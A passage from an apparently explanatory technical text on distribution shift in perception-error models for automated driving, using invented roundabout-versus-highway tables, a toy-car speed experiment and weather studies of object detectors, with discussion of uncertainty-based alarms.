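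Viewing angles also differ, since the camera records cars from all sides at the roundabout but mostly from behind on a highway. Occlusion at the roundabout comes partly from bushes, traffic lights and crossing traffic, which hide a car briefly. On a highway, a lorry in the same lane can hide the car in front of it for several minutes.

Objects also cross the edge of the image differently on a highway. At the roundabout, the detector missed 65% of objects in the first frame in which they came into view. Redford and colleagues think many of these objects were far away, and others had entered from the side and were still partly outside the image. An overtaking lorry also enters from the side, but it may be only a few metres per second faster than the camera and stay partly outside the image for much longer. The 65% is an average over distant objects and objects cut off by the edge, so it will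 be wrong wherever their proportions differ.

### Three reasons for a worse score

The miss rate for given recorded conditions c in a setting s, such as the roundabout or the highway, is

P(miss | c, s) = Σᵤ P(miss | c, u, s) × P(u | c, s)

where u is a condition that the model omits, such as the background. An error model trained at the roundabout has learned the left-hand side for the roundabout only. It can fail on the highway for three reasons.

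The highway may contain values of c that never occurred in training, such as a distance of 120 m to another car. The model then extrapolates, and its prediction may bear little relation to the detector's actual performance.

The omitted condition may occur with the recorded ones in different proportions on the two roads, which changes P(u | c, s). For example, distant cars may appear against trees at the roundabout and against the sky on the highway, while the detector responds to each background the same way on both roads.

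Finally, the detector may respond differently to the same conditions, which changes P(miss | c, u, s). Its software may have changed between the two recording campaigns, or its neural network may have been trained mainly on city streets and so perform poorly on highways.

Whether a difference between roads counts as a change in how often conditions occur or in how the detector responds to them depends on which conditions the developer can name. Five AI's detector has no memory, so identical images produce identical results on any road unless someone changes its software or settings. With both unchanged, any difference in results must come from the images. If fast driving blurs them, the detector seems to respond differently to the same conditions until someone labels the blur and it becomes another condition variable.

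### A test that separates the reasons

In an invented example, a developer records the distance and occlusion of 1,000 cars at a roundabout, all within 60 m of the camera, and of 2,000 cars on a highway, half of them more than 60 m away. The model has no data beyond 60 m, so it applies its miss rates for 30–60 m and predicts that the detector will miss 43% of these distant cars. The detector actually misses 55%.

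For the highway cars within 60 m, the model predicts a miss rate of 32.8%, but the detector misses only 20.2%. The model predicts too few misses for the cars farther away, and the two errors nearly cancel. Over all 2,000 cars, the predicted rate is 37.9% and the actual rate is 37.6%. A developer who compared only these totals would conclude that the model works well on highways.

The developer should therefore score the unfamiliar distances separately, then compare the remaining cars within matched bins of distance and occlusion.

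| Distance and occlusion | Roundabout cars | Missed | Highway cars | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 m, visible | 300 | 5% | 200 | 5% |
| Under 30 m, occluded | 400 | 20% | 100 | 20% |
| 30–60 m, visible | 100 | 34% | 500 | 16% |
| 30–60 m, occluded | 200 | 64% | 200 | 46% |
| All | 1,000 | 25.7% | 1,000 | 20.2% |

The bins under 30 m match, while both bins at 30–60 m differ by 18 percentage points. This makes a general change in the detector unlikely and suggests a cause that affects distant cars.

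The developer can also train one model on each setting and test both models on both settings. The next table assumes that the test cars are new but have the same miss rates and the same mix. The score is the one used for the two Markov models, averaged over the cars, and lower is better.

| Trained on | Tested on | Predicted miss rate | Actual miss rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Roundabout | 25.7% | 25.7% | 0.455 |
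| Roundabout | Highway | 32.8% | 20.2% | 0.502 |
| Highway | Highway | 20.2% | 20.2% | 0.448 |
| Highway | Roundabout | 20.3% | 25.7% | 0.477 |

On the same highway test cars, the roundabout model scores 0.502 and the highway model 0.448, so the highway model learned something that the roundabout model did not. Comparing the roundabout model's 0.502 on highway cars with its 0.455 on roundabout cars is less informative, because some sets of cars are harder for any model to predict.

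All four combinations of training and test road are worth running because the errors can go in opposite directions. The roundabout model predicts too many misses on the highway, which would cause false alarms in simulation. The highway model predicts too few misses at the roundabout, so a planner tested with it would look safer than it is.

Reweighting the roundabout miss rates to the highway mix, as in the adjustment formula, shows how much of the change comes from distance and occlusion:

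0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% + 0.5 × 34% + 0.2 × 64% = 32.8%

The different mix alone should therefore have raised the miss rate from 25.7% to 32.8%. Instead it fell to 20.2%, which leaves a gap of 12.6 points that distance and occlusion cannot explain. The raw difference between the two roads' miss rates is only 5.5 points, less than half of that gap.

Reweighting the miss rates is safer than reweighting the score. If the developer reweights the score to the highway mix, the roundabout model gets 0.541 on its own data, so its 0.502 on the highway looks like an improvement. The highway score is lower because the detector finds most of the distant visible cars there, which makes the results for those cars easier to predict, even though the model predicts a 34% miss rate for them, twice the true rate.

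### Adding the suspected condition

The developer now looks at distant cars from both settings, notices the trees, and has annotators label the background.

| Cars at 30–60 m | Roundabout | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, bright background | 2 of 20 missed (10%) | 40 of 400 missed (10%) |
| Visible, dark background | 32 of 80 missed (40%) | 40 of 100 missed (40%) |
| Occluded, bright background | 16 of 40 missed (40%) | 64 of 160 missed (40%) |
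| Occluded, dark background | 112 of 160 missed (70%) | 28 of 40 missed (70%) |

The miss rates now agree. At the roundabout, 80% of the distant cars appear against a dark background, compared with 20% on the highway. A model that includes the background, trained only on roundabout data, correctly predicts a miss rate of 20.2% for highway cars within 60 m. Omitting the background therefore explains the whole discrepancy.

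If the rates had still differed, for example 10% at the roundabout and 18% on the highway for visible cars against a bright background, the developer would have to look for another omitted condition or a change in the detector's response. One check is to retrain the detector with highway images. If the gap closes, unfamiliar scenery was probably the cause, just as unfamiliar images seemed to cause most of the loss at night in the Ithaca drives.

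Coarse bins can also produce a gap. If the highway cars in the 30–60 m bin are mostly 35 m away and the roundabout cars mostly 55 m away, distance alone could explain the different miss rates, even if the trees had no effect. Splitting the bin at 45 m would test this, since the gap should shrink if distance is responsible.

If adding the background to the model closes the gap between road types, that is good evidence, but not proof, that the background causes misses. Trees also cast shade, and the background label may be standing in for the shade. A developer can test this by changing only the background in a simulator. A road-type label such as "roundabout" or "highway" would also close the gap, but it would not explain the misses and would be useless on a country lane.

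The roundabout data contain only 20 distant visible cars against a bright background, so the 95% confidence interval for their 10% miss rate runs from about 1% to 32%. After using the highway data to find the problem, the developer should train the final model on data from both settings and test it on a third road.

With data from only one roundabout and one highway, the developer also cannot tell whether a difference comes from the type of road or from those two particular places. With several roads of each type, the developer could leave out one road at a time and use the others to predict the perception errors on it. If the predictions are as poor for a left-out highway as for a left-out roundabout, the problem is probably not specific to highways.

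### When a good score is misleading

If the developer had tested the original model on a second roundabout where trees also stand behind most distant cars, the model would again have predicted a miss rate of 34% for visible cars at 30–60 m, and the detector would again have missed 34%. This would show that the model works at a similar roundabout, but a tester who places a car on an open road in the simulator would still get 34% instead of 10%. A new setting can test the model's use of distance only if the relationship between distance and background is different there.

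The real roundabout data could mislead in a similar way. In those data, distance does not affect errors in height, which Redford and colleagues attribute to their system's assumption that the ground is flat. A test on a flat highway would seem to confirm this finding. But where the road ahead climbs at 3%, a car 100 m away is 3 m higher than the system assumes, while one 20 m away is only 0.6 m higher, so distance would matter a great deal. For this kind of error, a hilly city street could be a much better test than a highway.

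A random split of the roundabout data cannot reveal the problem. In the invented example, about 80% of the distant cars in each half appear against dark trees. A model fitted to one half learns a miss rate of 34% for distant visible cars, and the detector misses about 34% of them in the other half. More data would only bring the two figures closer together. Redford and colleagues also trained and tested on data from the same roundabout, so the better score of the Markov model with occlusion does not show that the model would work elsewhere.

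Having nearly identical images in the training and test data is a separate problem. Roosild (2022), in *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift*, a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, calculated this overlap for a driving network that takes three consecutive video frames as input. Neighbouring examples share two of their three frames, so a random split would have put 96% of the test frames into the training data as well. Roosild cut the recordings into chunks and kept a continuous part of each chunk for testing, which reduced the overlap to 9.3%. This makes the score a more reliable measure of driving under the same conditions, but even a split with no overlap would leave the links between conditions unchanged.

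### Driving speed as a hidden condition

Roosild then varied a condition in testing that had been constant during training. The networks steer a toy car directly from camera images, so they are not error models, but the experiment used all four combinations of training and test settings.

The car drove round an indoor track at two speeds, with average lap times of 14.8 and 24.3 seconds. Roosild kept most other conditions the same by running the car only at night and in one direction, and by fixing the track walls in place. An earlier network drove the car for the recordings because it steered more smoothly than a person. Roosild trained separate networks on the fast and slow recordings. Some took one image as input and others took three consecutive images, but none took speed as an input.

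The steering error in the table is the average difference between a network's steering and the recorded steering. An intervention means the car hit a wall and could not continue by itself.

| Input | Trained at | Tested at | Steering error on recordings | Interventions in 20 laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Fast | Fast | 0.0237 | 2 |
| One image | Fast | Slow | 0.0266 | 16 |
| One image | Slow | Slow | 0.0232 | 0 |
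| One image | Slow | Fast | 0.0473 | 10 |
| Three images | Fast | Fast | 0.0612 | 8 |
| Three images | Fast | Slow | 0.0614 | 19 |
| Three images | Slow | Slow | 0.0888 | 0 |
| Three images | Slow | Fast | 0.1298 | 20 |

Every network drove worse at the unfamiliar speed. The correct steering for a given image depends on speed. A fast car has to turn earlier and more sharply, partly because calculating the angle and moving the wheels take time. The network trained at low speed turned too late at high speed and hit the outer wall, while the one trained at high speed turned too early at low speed and hit the inner corner. Unfamiliar images cannot explain the failures of the one-image networks, since a single image looks much the same at either speed. As with the trees, a hidden condition, here speed, had affected the relationship that the network learned, and the test changed it.

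The three-image networks had an additional problem because consecutive images differ more when the car moves faster. Roosild compared the values inside these networks at familiar and unfamiliar speeds and could tell the two apart almost perfectly. The result was similar for artificial fast recordings made from the slow ones, so other differences between the drives are unlikely to explain it. The same test can therefore involve both unfamiliar inputs and a changed relationship.

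Some of these failures were hard to predict from the steering errors on recordings. The three-image network trained on fast driving had almost the same error on fast and slow recordings. On the slow recordings, its error was lower than that of the network trained on slow driving. A developer who chose between the two by this error would have picked the network that needed 19 interventions over the one that needed none.

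Driving a toy car is very different from driving on a highway, and the results come from one track with only 20 laps for each combination. But small errors can add up when a planner acts on them, even if their average is good. Tests of an error model on a new type of road should therefore compare the planner's behaviour as well as the scores, as Hanselmann and colleagues did with EMPERROR.

### Detectors trained only on clear days

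A larger experiment with real road images shows how hard it is to change only one condition by switching datasets. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* tests five object detectors trained on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. The test images were other clear images from BDD100K and the fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC. The results are again evidence about detectors rather than error models.

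The performance measure is mean average precision, which accounts for both missed and false detections and is averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people. The "drop" is the percentage of that score lost relative to clear BDD100K images, with any improvement counted as zero. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts of labelled objects.

| Test images | Number of images | Drop across the five detectors | Cars per image | People per image |
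|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day (BDD100K) | 3,563 | baseline | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| Fog (ACDC) | 490 | 0–3% | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Rain (ACDC) | 1,661 | 19–35% | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Snow (ACDC) | 496 | 16–24% | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Night (ACDC) | 487 | 50–63% | 4.1 | 1.7 |

The clear images come from the United States and the ACDC images from Switzerland, so the streets, vehicles and cameras change along with the weather. The ACDC images also contain fewer than half as many cars per image, so fewer cars probably hide one another. The paper nevertheless attributes the drops solely to the change in environmental conditions.

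This could explain why fog appears almost harmless. The detector YOLO11m scored 0.68 on the clear American images and 0.69 on the foggy Swiss ones. If it would have scored 0.80 on the same Swiss roads in clear weather, for example, then fog lowered its score by 0.11. The experiment did not include a clear-weather test on ACDC's roads, so the effect of fog is unknown. Comparing clear Swiss images with the clear American ones would measure the effect of moving to another country and dataset, and comparing them with the foggy Swiss ones would measure the effect of fog.

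The results for buses are similarly hard to interpret. Every detector's score for buses fell by 45–68% in rain and snow. Swiss buses may look different from the American ones in the training data, but this should also have lowered the score in fog, where it did not fall. However, the foggy images contain only 23 buses, too few to rule out an effect of the country.

The large drop at night is more convincing, although its size depends heavily on a small number of buses and trucks. YOLO11m's performance fell by 22% for cars and 35% for people, but by 78% for buses and 91% for trucks. The overall figure weights all four types equally, even though the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. With only cars and people, the drop would be 27% instead of 54%. An error model for night driving should treat the four types separately, but 22 trucks are far too few to fit a model for trucks.

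### Alarms for unfamiliar conditions

Labelling recordings from every new road is expensive, so developers would like an automatic warning when a perception system leaves the conditions it was trained for. A drop in the detector's confidence is an unreliable warning. In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then rotated the digits by up to 90 degrees. The network's performance fell by more than 90%, but its confidence fell by only 14%.

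Vogt and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty by running the network several times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its internal connections each time, and measuring how much the answers vary. For the rotated digits, this uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the network's error, compared with about 0.84 for confidence. They aim to warn the driver or slow the vehicle when the uncertainty passes a threshold.

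Confidence can remain accurate while a detector misses more objects. In the clear-weather study, researchers compared each detector's confidence with how often its detections were correct. The average mismatch for YOLO11m was 0.021 on clear days and 0.014 at night, although its overall performance had fallen by more than half. This check covers only reported detections. A pedestrian the detector misses has no confidence value, so developers cannot use the check to measure false negatives.

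An alarm based on an error model's inputs also cannot detect a change in something those inputs leave out. Software can easily flag a simulated car at 120 m if the training data end at 60 m. But the roundabout model in the invented example has no input for the background, so a visible car 50 m away resembles the training data whatever stands behind it. No such alarm would go off, and the model would return 34% on the open highway, as it did in front of the trees. Finding that error still requires a labelled sample of highway recordings.
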